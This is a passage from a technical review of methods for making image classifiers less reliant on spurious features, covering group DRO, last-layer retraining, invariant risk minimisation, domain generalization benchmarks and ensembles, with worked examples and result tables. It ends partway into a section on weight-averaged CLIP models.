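When a test confirms that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, the developer can try to remove that reliance through training. Several methods do this well on benchmarks where the feature is known. They differ mainly in how much knowledge of the feature they require beforehand.

### Minimising the largest group loss

If every training image has a label for the spurious feature as well as for the class, the developer can divide the images into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on that dataset, replaces the average loss of standard training with the largest group loss:

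min over θ of max over g of (1/n₍g₎) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n₍g₎ images in group g

In standard training, the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. Under group DRO, they determine the whole loss whenever their average loss is the highest of any group. The algorithm approximates this by keeping a weight for each group and raising the weights of groups with high losses. The trained classifier doesn't need group labels.

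This method works less well when the network can memorise its training set, because once it fits every image, the loss is near zero for every group, including the worst. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for standard training. On a hair-colour task, both scored 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a much stronger penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every image. Group DRO then reached 84.6% and 86.7% on the two tasks. Standard training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because it kept the average loss low by doing worse on the rare groups.

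Small groups were still easier to memorise than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n₍g₎ to each group's loss, where n₍g₎ is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

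After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% and standard training 63.7%. Sampling all four groups equally often reached 88.0%, so most of the gain on this dataset came from balancing the groups.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) got a similar result while leaving most of the network unchanged. They trained a network in the standard way, discarded its last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set with the same number of images from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

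The last layer only weighs features that the earlier layers have computed, so the original network must have learned to recognise the birds but given that evidence too little weight. In the earlier example of a crow at sea, water adds 4 to the score for "waterbird" and the bird's body subtracts only 1. In a balanced set, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so its best weight is zero and the body determines the classification. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores of real networks on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

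They confirmed the explanation by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images with matching background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched birds recognised birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. But all three networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned much about birds before training on Waterbirds. In networks without pretraining, the result depended on the features. When a handwritten digit always matched the photograph below it, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, a new last layer could recover only part of the information about the photograph. When 1% or 5% of the training images were mismatched, it recovered nearly all of that information.

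A network can also lose a core feature before its last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrains a classifier on features selected from all layers, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Retraining only the last layer also leaves some biases largely in place. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

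### Without group labels for the training images

An early version of the network can partly replace the missing labels. In Just Train Twice (2021), a second network trains with extra weight on the training images that a first network misclassified. If the first network used only the background, its errors on Waterbirds would be exactly the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. Counting each of them 19 times would give 3,496 landbirds on water and 1,064 waterbirds on land. The background would then no longer predict the class, because these numbers almost equal the 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

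Real errors are less tidy. The first network gets some mismatched birds right, and its errors include blurred or mislabelled images, which then also gain weight. Kirichenko and colleagues compare the results on Waterbirds:

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | choosing settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
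| Group DRO | training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | last layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Error upweighting can't help if the training data contain no exceptions. The method in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* doesn't depend on errors. It attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main one and alternates between two steps:

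1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the class from the features at that layer. The main network trains as usual and gets no feedback from the auxiliary one.
2. The auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers below it change, until it gives every class the same probability.

The second step erases the features the auxiliary network was using, so the later layers have to learn harder ones. Attaching the auxiliary network higher up, or giving it more layers, lets the sieve find and erase more complex features. On images of digits above photographs, the sieve suppressed the digit and made the photograph's class easier to read from the later layers. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy improved by about 11% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 33%.

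The sieve does not distinguish spurious features from other easily learned ones. The researchers chose its settings by accuracy on validation images (labelled images kept out of training). If the background matched the bird in all of those images too, a network that no longer used the background would score no better on them than one that still did, and might score worse.

### Changing the images

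Counterfactual augmentation adds training images that have been edited to change one feature. For example, pasting a duck onto a lawn and keeping the label "waterbird" directly weakens the link between waterbirds and water in the training data. But the duck must remain recognisable after the edit, which isn't guaranteed when one program makes thousands of edits and another checks them.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many bad edits a simple linear classifier can tolerate. Suppose that the core feature agrees with the label in a share p of the training images, and that a fraction δ of the edits accidentally reverse it. It then agrees in a share

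p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

of the edited images. If one spurious feature remains, which agrees with the label in a share ρ of them, the classifier follows the core feature in a conflict only if the core feature is still the more reliable of the two. This requires

δ < (p − ρ)/(2p − 1)

With p = 0.95, the classifier tolerates up to 16.7% bad edits when ρ = 0.80, but only 5.6% when ρ = 0.90. If both features otherwise agree with every label, even one bad edit can be too many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy fell to zero once the classifier had fitted the single bad edit. Penalising large weights made the classifier more tolerant again.

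Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, remove whatever the network currently depends on, rather than editing a feature that someone has named. Their method divides a picture, such as one of a goose, into regions and picks a similar class, such as a coot. It then selects regions one at a time, looking for those whose removal shifts the score from "goose" towards "coot". A filter keeps only selections whose removal reduces the goose's lead while preserving what the picture shows. The method fills the selected regions with blurred, smoothed or averaged content and trains the network on the result with the original label. With a CLIP network, accuracy rose by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes.

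These gains don't show that the network relies less on spurious features. The method masks core and spurious regions alike, so it mainly trains the network to classify images from less evidence. If it masked the whole goose and kept the label, which the filter is meant to prevent, it would train the network to recognise geese by the lake behind them.

### Guiding the explanations

A developer who has outlined the object in each training image could also penalise saliency maps that highlight anything else. But the network might learn to produce better maps without changing how it classifies. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this on small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs, with one of three spurious features added: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The added feature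 agreed with the class in up to 95% of the training images.

The study compared four additions to standard training. Two change the input, by training on the object alone or by discouraging confident answers when the object is missing. The other two change the map of which parts of the image influence the classifier's answer, by penalising influence outside the object or by matching the map to the object's outline.

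To see which evidence a network used, the researchers tested it on images with only the object and on images with only the spurious feature. The difference in accuracy,

Φ = A(object only) − A(spurious feature only),

is positive if the network does better with the object. A rise in Φ can come from either term, so they also report both accuracies.

Training on the object alone gave the clearest improvement. Methods that changed the input raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the spurious feature no longer predicted the class, and made the networks rely more on the object. Methods that changed the map increased the object's share of the map's total weight by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy under the test conditions, so even these gains are optimistic.

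In one case, the researchers combined all four additions in a network that had learned to use the coloured square. Accuracy improved, the network relied more on the object, and its maps highlighted the object more. But the maps became worse at predicting which pixels affected the answer. The researchers interpret this to mean that the maps had shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour had. No method worked as well against the colour cast, because it also covers the object, so cutting out the background doesn't remove it.

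### Separating the features inside the network

Feature disentanglement tries to keep the spurious feature in a part of the network that doesn't affect the answer. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, a network reduces each medical image to four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, predict a confounder such as the patient's sex. Training minimises

classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

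where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The researchers compared several versions of D, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information, both of which are zero in theory only if the parts are independent. They also tested an adversarial method, which trains the network to make the confounder unpredictable from its features. The simplest alternative was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations of disease and confounder.

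In training, 95% of the images had the usual combination of disease label and confounder. The table shows AUROCs on test sets where this was reversed. The chest X-ray task was to find fluid around the lungs, with sex as the confounder. The eye-scan task was to find deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the confounder. "Leakage" is how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part meant for the disease, so 50% is ideal.

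| Method | X-rays | Eye scans | Leakage, X-rays | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

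On X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as the best methods; the difference of 0.01 is well within the variation between training runs. The better methods removed much more information about sex from the disease features, but this hardly affected the diagnosis. On eye scans, combining rebalancing with distance correlation seems to have helped, although results for rebalancing alone varied widely.

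Penalizing distance correlation helped little on X-rays without rebalancing. One likely reason is that when disease and sex agree in 95% of the images, two parts of the model that predict them accurately can't be independent, so the penalty interferes with accurate prediction. There must be other reasons too, because the mutual-information method succeeded without rebalancing.

All these methods, including rebalancing, need the confounder's label for every training image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, point out that hospitals record this information inconsistently. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images selected to exclude the spurious feature. A "student" network then learns from the full data while matching the teacher's class probabilities at several layers.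 In many cases, the student did about as well as a network trained only on unbiased data. But someone still has to know the spurious feature well enough to select the teacher's images.

### Several spurious features at once

Most of these benchmarks contain one spurious feature that the researchers already know about. Müller and Berens note that a network may start relying on another once training has suppressed the first, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about COVID-19 X-rays. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly notes that a test for a known shortcut can't establish that the network now uses relevant features.

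Training a classifier to rely less on one spurious feature can make it rely more on another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole problem in 2023, after the arcade game. They observed it on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car.

Alavi shows that accuracy can fall in some groups even if the network's reliance on the remaining feature doesn't grow. In his linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the score of the correct class if it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount if it contradicts it. Suppose that the car counts for 2, the background for 3 and the nearby object for 1.5. The classifier is right if the total is above zero:

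| Background | Object | No correction | Object's influence removed | Background's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| agrees | contradicts | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| contradicts | agrees | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| contradicts | contradicts | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Removing the object's influence makes the classifier wrong in the third row, where the object had compensated for a misleading background, but the lowest score still rises from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more spurious features never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Removing all of them is not always necessary. Here, if only the background's influence is removed, the classifier gets all four groups right because the car then outweighs the object.

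The proof assumes that training removes a feature's influence entirely. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples in a simulation, the features kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. He reports that image networks showed the predicted pattern of gains and losses, although the additive rule only approximates their behavior. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, acknowledges that the effects of interactions between shortcuts are still unknown.

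Suppressing one spurious feature doesn't always strengthen the others. Stojnić and colleagues used one set of changes to the training images to reduce interference from compression, resizing and camera type at once. The traces these leave may depend on the same low-level features, so a change that weakens one weakens them all. There is less reason to expect a single change to reduce reliance on both a background and a nearby object.

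### Choosing the settings

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose between networks trained with different settings, such as how much extra weight to give to errors. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods use group-labelled validation data for this. Choosing by average accuracy would have misled Sagawa and colleagues, since standard training had a higher average on Waterbirds than group DRO (97.0% against 93.5%). Kirichenko and colleagues suggest using any available group-labelled images to improve the network as well as to choose its settings.

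Without any such information, no method can reliably identify the spurious feature because, as Alavi notes, two causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will remain predictive. His procedure tries to supply the missing information by using language and image models to describe the classifier's mistakes and suggest edits. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when the edits came from a library of the exact ones that suit each benchmark. When the procedure generated the edits itself, it improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

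## Do causal features hold up better in new conditions?

Comparing data from several sources sometimes shows which features to trust, because two explanations that fit the same training data can make different predictions about data collected elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do, but cows have the same shape in both. The link between cows and grass is strong but varies between the countries, which suggests that it won't hold everywhere. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards this evidence.

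Researchers call a set of data gathered under one set of conditions an environment, or a domain. The case for causal features has four steps:

1. When conditions change, the mechanism by which its causes produce the label stays the same.
2. Other features can lose their link with the label, or reverse it, because that link depends on the conditions.
3. A predictor that uses all the causes and nothing else therefore keeps working in new conditions.
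4. A relation that stays the same across many different environments is probably causal, so comparing environments can identify the causes.

The first step is an assumption about the world. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) traces the assumption's use in this field to invariant causal prediction, a statistical method from 2016. The fourth step is the most likely to fail in practice, because a relation can stay the same across a few environments by chance.

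### A linear example

A small example adapted from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what a predictor gains and loses by using only causes. Let Y be the number to predict, X₁ one of its causes and X₂ one of its effects:

Y = X₁ + N₁

X₂ = Y + N₂

X₁ and the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With X₁ alone, the best prediction of Y is X₁, and the mean squared error is 1. With both features, the best prediction is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. The two features differ from Y by independent errors of variance 1, so averaging them cuts the mean squared error to 0.5.

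Now suppose that X₂ reverses its sign in new conditions, so that X₂ = −Y + N₂. The second predictor then misses Y by

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = X₁ + 1.5N₁ − 0.5N₂

and its mean squared error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. Milder changes do less damage:

| What happens to X₂ | Error with X₁ alone | Error with both |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| the variance of its noise rises from 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| it keeps its spread but loses all connection with Y and X₁ | 1 | 2 |
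| it reverses its sign | 1 | 3.5 |

If the relationship between X₂ and Y reverses in a share r of new cases and stays the same in the rest, the average error with both features is 0.5 + 3r. This exceeds 1, the error with the causal feature alone, once r is more than one sixth. If X₂ instead becomes unrelated to Y in those cases, the threshold is one third. Below these thresholds, the predictor that also uses the effect, X₂, is more accurate on average.

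The causal predictor therefore gives up some accuracy while X₂ is reliable in exchange for protection when X₂ fails, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often and how badly X₂ fails. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst environment. By that standard, the predictor that uses only X₁ is best, because new conditions could set X₂ to a million. The worst case is also the relevant one when an attacker controls X₂.

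Causal features are only guaranteed to hold up in new conditions if the predictor uses all the causes. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) prove in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* that a predictor using some of the causes can look invariant in training and still fail. Suppose that Y = X₁ + Z + N₁, where X₁ and Z are causes of Y, N₁ is noise, and Z and N₁ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A predictor that uses only X₁ has a mean squared error of 2 in every training environment, as long as Z has the same distribution in all of them. If Z averages 3 in new conditions, the error rises to 2 + 3² = 11.

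### What "causal" can mean for an image

In a table of patients, one column may record a cause of the disease recorded in another. An image has only pixels, and if anything the object it shows causes them, rather than the reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two fictional students disagree about what follows from this.

One student says that the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf considers recognising handwritten digits an anticausal problem, meaning that it infers a cause from its effects. The writer's idea of a digit causes the pixels. In that case, the stable mechanism runs from the class to its appearance, and the reverse relation, which a classifier needs, can change even for a core feature. Suppose that 90% of gulls and 10% of ducks look white in blurred photographs. Where gulls and ducks are equally common, a white bird has a 90% chance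 of being a gull. Where only a tenth of the birds are gulls, the chance is 50%, although the birds look the same as before.

The other student replies that image classifiers predict labels that people write after looking at the pixels, so on this view the pixels do cause the label. People would give the same picture the same label wherever it came from, so the relation is stable and ordinary training has a good chance of success. The students add that this doesn't cover every task. For example, the label for an X-ray may come from a biopsy of the patient's tumour rather than from the image. A stable relation between whole images and labels also doesn't determine how a network will classify a kind of image that was absent from its training data, such as a duck on a lawn.

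Most researchers avoid choosing whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. They assume instead that hidden factors generate each image. Some of these factors, called invariant features, have the same relation to the label in every environment, and the others, called environmental features, don't. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in their model the data look the same whether the label causes the invariant features or the other way round. In work on images, "causal feature" therefore often means little more than "feature with a stable relation to the label", which is a weaker property than the word "causal" suggests. For example, a decoy duck has the shape of a duck without being one, and comparing data from different hospitals or countries would not protect a classifier from this mistake.

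### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It divides a network into a part Φ, which computes features from the input, and a final classifier w. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that make

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

as small as possible, on the condition that w is the best classifier for the features Φ in every environment at once. Here w ∘ Φ means that w acts on the output of Φ. If the features include one whose link with the label varies, the best w usually varies too, and the condition rules those features out.

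Checking the condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step of training. The practical version fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ produce the final score, and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the scores by a slightly different number would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, 1 isn't the best multiplier there, and the penalty is above zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

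In the linear example, suppose that a second environment has the same equations, but X₁ and N₁ have a variance of 3. The best weights for the two features were ½ and ½ in the first environment, and they are ¼ and ¾ in the second. The best weight for X₁ alone is 1 in both. The totals for two predictors are:

| Predictor | Error, first environment | Error, second environment | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
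| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 + λ |
| X₁ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Standard training would choose the first predictor over the second because the first has lower error in both environments. Minimising the largest error across environments, as group DRO does across groups, would also choose the first. IRM favours X₁ once its penalty weight λ exceeds 2.5.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, in which a digit's colour predicts the label well in training but is misleading in the test. For the environments, they used two batches of training images in which colour was reliable to different degrees. A network trained the standard way scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%, so its test score was fairly close to that of a network trained on grey images.

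### Too few environments

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. Photographs have many more features that could vary, and Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM's success depends on how the number of environments compares with the number of these features. In their model, each environmental feature follows a bell curve whose average depends on the class and the environment, and every environment supplies unlimited data. They prove that if the features combine linearly, IRM recovers the ideal predictor when there are more environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, the best solution to IRM's objective uses environmental features.

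For example, suppose that waterbirds tend to appear with reeds in one environment and with waves in another. If the average waterbird scores 2 for reeds and 0 for waves in the first environment, and the reverse in the second, the sum of the two scores averages 2 in both. With equal noise, the best weight for that sum is the same in both environments, so the sum passes as an invariant feature. A third environment in which waterbirds appear with neither would show that it isn't invariant. Ming and colleagues' proof about confident answers to images without a bird relies on the same kind of coincidence.

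Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy IRM's condition using only environmental features. When those features are informative enough, it can also make fewer training errors than the ideal predictor.

For non-linear networks the result is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else, as standard training would. With 1,000 environmental features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about three in a hundred trillion training inputs, so the difference barely affects the penalty. In a new environment far enough from the training data, it behaves like the standard predictor on nearly every input. If the link between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, its accuracy can be close to zero. The theorem shows that IRM's objective doesn't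 exclude such a predictor, but not whether gradient descent would find it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) identifies two more problems with IRM. In one simple setting, several predictors are invariant across the training environments, and IRM chooses one that has a lower training loss but does worse in new conditions. In a finite sample, even a truly invariant predictor may appear to vary slightly between environments, so IRM can reject it.

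### The record on benchmarks

The most influential comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM. They built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, and compared nine training methods on it under the same rules. For each method, they trained models on some domains and tested them on one the models hadn't seen. Carefully implemented standard training matched or beat the best results on all seven datasets.

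Earlier studies had chosen settings such as λ in different ways, so their results were hard to compare fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for handling new domains is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

Those results are from 2020, but later comparisons are similar. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), standard training averaged 60.6% across art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs, against 58.0% for IRM. On Wilds, a collection of harder and more realistic tests, most specialised methods again did about as well as standard training. The paper's own method, also based on a causal argument, improved on standard training in almost every dataset. So the poor results come from IRM and closely related methods, and other uses of causal reasoning may do better.

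The comparison may also make standard training look better than it is. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that DomainBed's rules don't address pretrained weights, which may already have been trained on images like those in the supposedly unseen domain.

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of failures to generalize in the methods themselves. They prove that a predictor can be optimal in every domain only if it is optimal in each training domain and its internal features keep all the information about the label that the causal factors carry. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee success. A guarantee would require, for example, training domains that contain every combination of causal and environmental features, which for Waterbirds means all four combinations of bird and background.

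Developers with data from a few domains can't check whether they have met the conditions of such a guarantee. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods which enforce invariance anyway may discard useful information, and so violate a requirement that standard training would have met. If the training data contain every combination, an invariance method can add little. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same point about training environments that cover everything a classifier will encounter.

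The case for causal features assumes that the training domains together include every value of the causal factors. If a classifier learns to recognize waterbirds only from gulls and ducks, causal features give it no particular advantage on penguins.

### All features against causal features

IRM has to find the causal features as well as use them, so its failures don't show that causal features are unhelpful. A fairer test would give the model the causal features directly. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target, trained models on either those features or all features, and compared the models on a domain left out of training.

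In every case Nastl and Hardt tested, models with all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the original domain and in the new one. The models restricted to causes also lost no less accuracy when moved to the new domain. Training methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard training on the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover the causes automatically either failed to run or chose variables that did no better than the ones the researchers selected.

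The linear example explains the first finding. An effect of Y stays useful until the variance of its noise triples, and most real changes of place or time may be milder than that. The second finding fits the theory less well. In the example, the error with X₁ alone doesn't change when X₂ does, but in the second finding the causal models lost as much accuracy as the others. Either the link between causes and label changed too, or the tables left out important causes, like Z in the extended example.

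*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) finds evidence for the first explanation. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal changed their relation to the label between domains, while some non-causal features did not. The paper concludes that the assumptions of the causal argument failed in the experiments, which therefore don't test whether causal predictors do better when those assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less useful to a developer, who would have to know beforehand which causal relations will stay fixed.

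The data in this study are tabular, with columns that each have a meaning, such as a person's age. This limits what the results imply for images. A causal approach is harder to apply to photographs because nobody can select causal pixels the way they can select causal columns, by thinking about what each one means. The spurious features of images may also be less stable than the extra columns in a table, since a duck's background changes whenever it walks from a pond to a lawn.

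### Do the benchmarks contain reversals?

If the non-causal features in a benchmark never reverse their correlation with the label, using them doesn't lower accuracy, and a method that avoids them can only look worse. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. They start from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on the new domain.

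If a benchmark's test data reverses a correlation that models rely on, models that are more accurate on familiar data should be less accurate on the test data. On Colored MNIST, for example, standard training is more accurate than IRM on familiar data but much less accurate on the test data. Where accuracy rises together on both, what the better models learned from the familiar data is still useful in the new domain. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that standard training leads on such datasets because they lack the shifts they are supposed to test.

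Harmful reversals may be more common than this pattern suggests. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method that searches a benchmark for images on which the pattern does not hold. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the images from the new domain.

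A search of this kind will find some such images in almost any collection, so the size of the subsets and their coherent content are better evidence than their existence. The subsets show that an average over a whole domain can hide harm from spurious features, much as average accuracy hid the errors on waterbirds on land. To find out whether IRM would have avoided this harm, one would have to compare training methods on the subsets themselves.

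The dispute is partly about what a benchmark is for. A developer who expects conditions like those in DomainBed has good reason to use standard training with all the features, but one who expects reversals, including those caused by an opponent, learns little from a test that doesn't include them.

### Features that are both necessary and sufficient

A feature can be causal, with a perfectly stable relation to the label, and still classify badly. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, illustrate this with cats and foxes. A cat's feet are sufficient evidence of a cat but not necessary, since some pictures don't show the feet. Pointed ears are necessary but not sufficient, because foxes have them too. A short muzzle comes close to being both. (Vuong and colleagues also write of necessity and sufficiency, but they mean conditions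 for success in new domains, not properties of a feature.)

Yang and colleagues measure the combination with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), a quantity from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is the probability that the label would be "cat" with the feature and would not be "cat" without it. Under two conditions, it reduces to a difference that one can estimate from data:

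PNS = P(cat | feature present) − P(cat | feature absent)

The first condition, exogeneity, is that adding the feature by intervention changes the probability of the label exactly as much as observing it does. The second, monotonicity, is that the feature never works in both directions, making some animals cats and others not. With invented figures for a collection that is half cats and half foxes, the measure gives:

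| Feature | Cats with it | Foxes with it | P(cat), present | P(cat), absent | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat's feet | 75% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| pointed ears | 100% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| short muzzle | 98% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The two shortfalls correspond to the two errors on partial matches, rejecting unusual members of the class and accepting impostors. A classifier that relies on feet rejects the quarter of cats whose feet are out of sight, and one that relies on pointed ears accepts 80% of the foxes. Invariance alone doesn't prevent either error, because each feature may behave the same way in every environment. This applies to core features as much as to any others.

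Yang and colleagues designed a training method that looks for features with a high PNS, and report that it outperformed leading alternatives on artificial and real data. But the score depends on which examples the data contain. A short muzzle separates cats from foxes, but would be less useful if the data also included pugs. In the paper's own example, every cat in the training data shows its feet, so visible feet would look necessary until the data included a cat without them. The proof that the method carries over to new data therefore has a separate term for inputs outside the range of the training data, and training can't reduce the uncertainty about those inputs.

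The simple difference also can't be used to distinguish core features from spurious ones. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds on water backgrounds are waterbirds, compared with 56 of the 3,554 on land backgrounds. The difference is 0.852 − 0.016 = 0.836, which would make the background look like an excellent feature. Its true PNS is zero, because changing the background doesn't change whether the bird is a waterbird. The estimate is wrong because the background violates exogeneity. Detecting that requires knowing how the images were made, or running an experiment that changes the background but not the bird.

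## Does using many different features protect a classifier?

When developers don't know which features will stay reliable, they can combine many of them so that no single feature determines the answer. They usually do this with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one answer. An ensemble can do well even if all its models rely on spurious features, as long as those features cause different errors in different models.

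### How two wrong models can give a right answer

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, cows stand on grass, camels have brown fur, and dogs are black and stand on a floor. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, so the grass biases it towards "cow". The other uses shape and fur, so the brown fur biases it towards "camel".

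In the formal version, each model uses two core features and three spurious ones, and every feature adds 1 to the score of the class it indicates. If the first model's spurious features all indicate "cow" and the second model's all indicate "camel", the scores are:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 3 | 0 | cow |
| Second model | 2 | 0 | 3 | camel |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | dog |

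Both models give "dog" the same support, so averaging preserves it. Each wrong class gets support from only one model, so averaging halves it. The average correctly predicts "dog", though with only 45% confidence, compared with the first model's 71% confidence in "cow".

The example works only if the core features have enough weight and there are at least three classes. If the core features added only 1 to the score for "dog" instead of 2, the average would be (1, 1.5, 1.5), which is still wrong. With two classes, two wrong models both give the same wrong class the higher score, so their average does too. For example, if two networks both classify a duck on a lawn as a landbird, averaging their scores won't correct the error.

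Lin and colleagues also calculate how often an ensemble fails when conditions change. If each spurious feature has a 90% chance of losing its link with the class and indicating one of the three classes at random, it indicates a wrong class 60% of the time. One model is then right 86.5% of the time, and the average of two models with no features in common is right 97.3% of the time. A single model scores a wrong class above the right one only if all three of its spurious features indicate that same wrong class. The average does so only if at least five of the six spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which is much less likely.

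### Results on photographs

The theory was meant to explain the success of WiSE-FT, a 2022 method that averages the weights of two versions of CLIP. One is the original, and the other has had further training on ImageNet (fine-tuning). Lin and colleagues compared the models on ImageNet and on five related test sets, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses:

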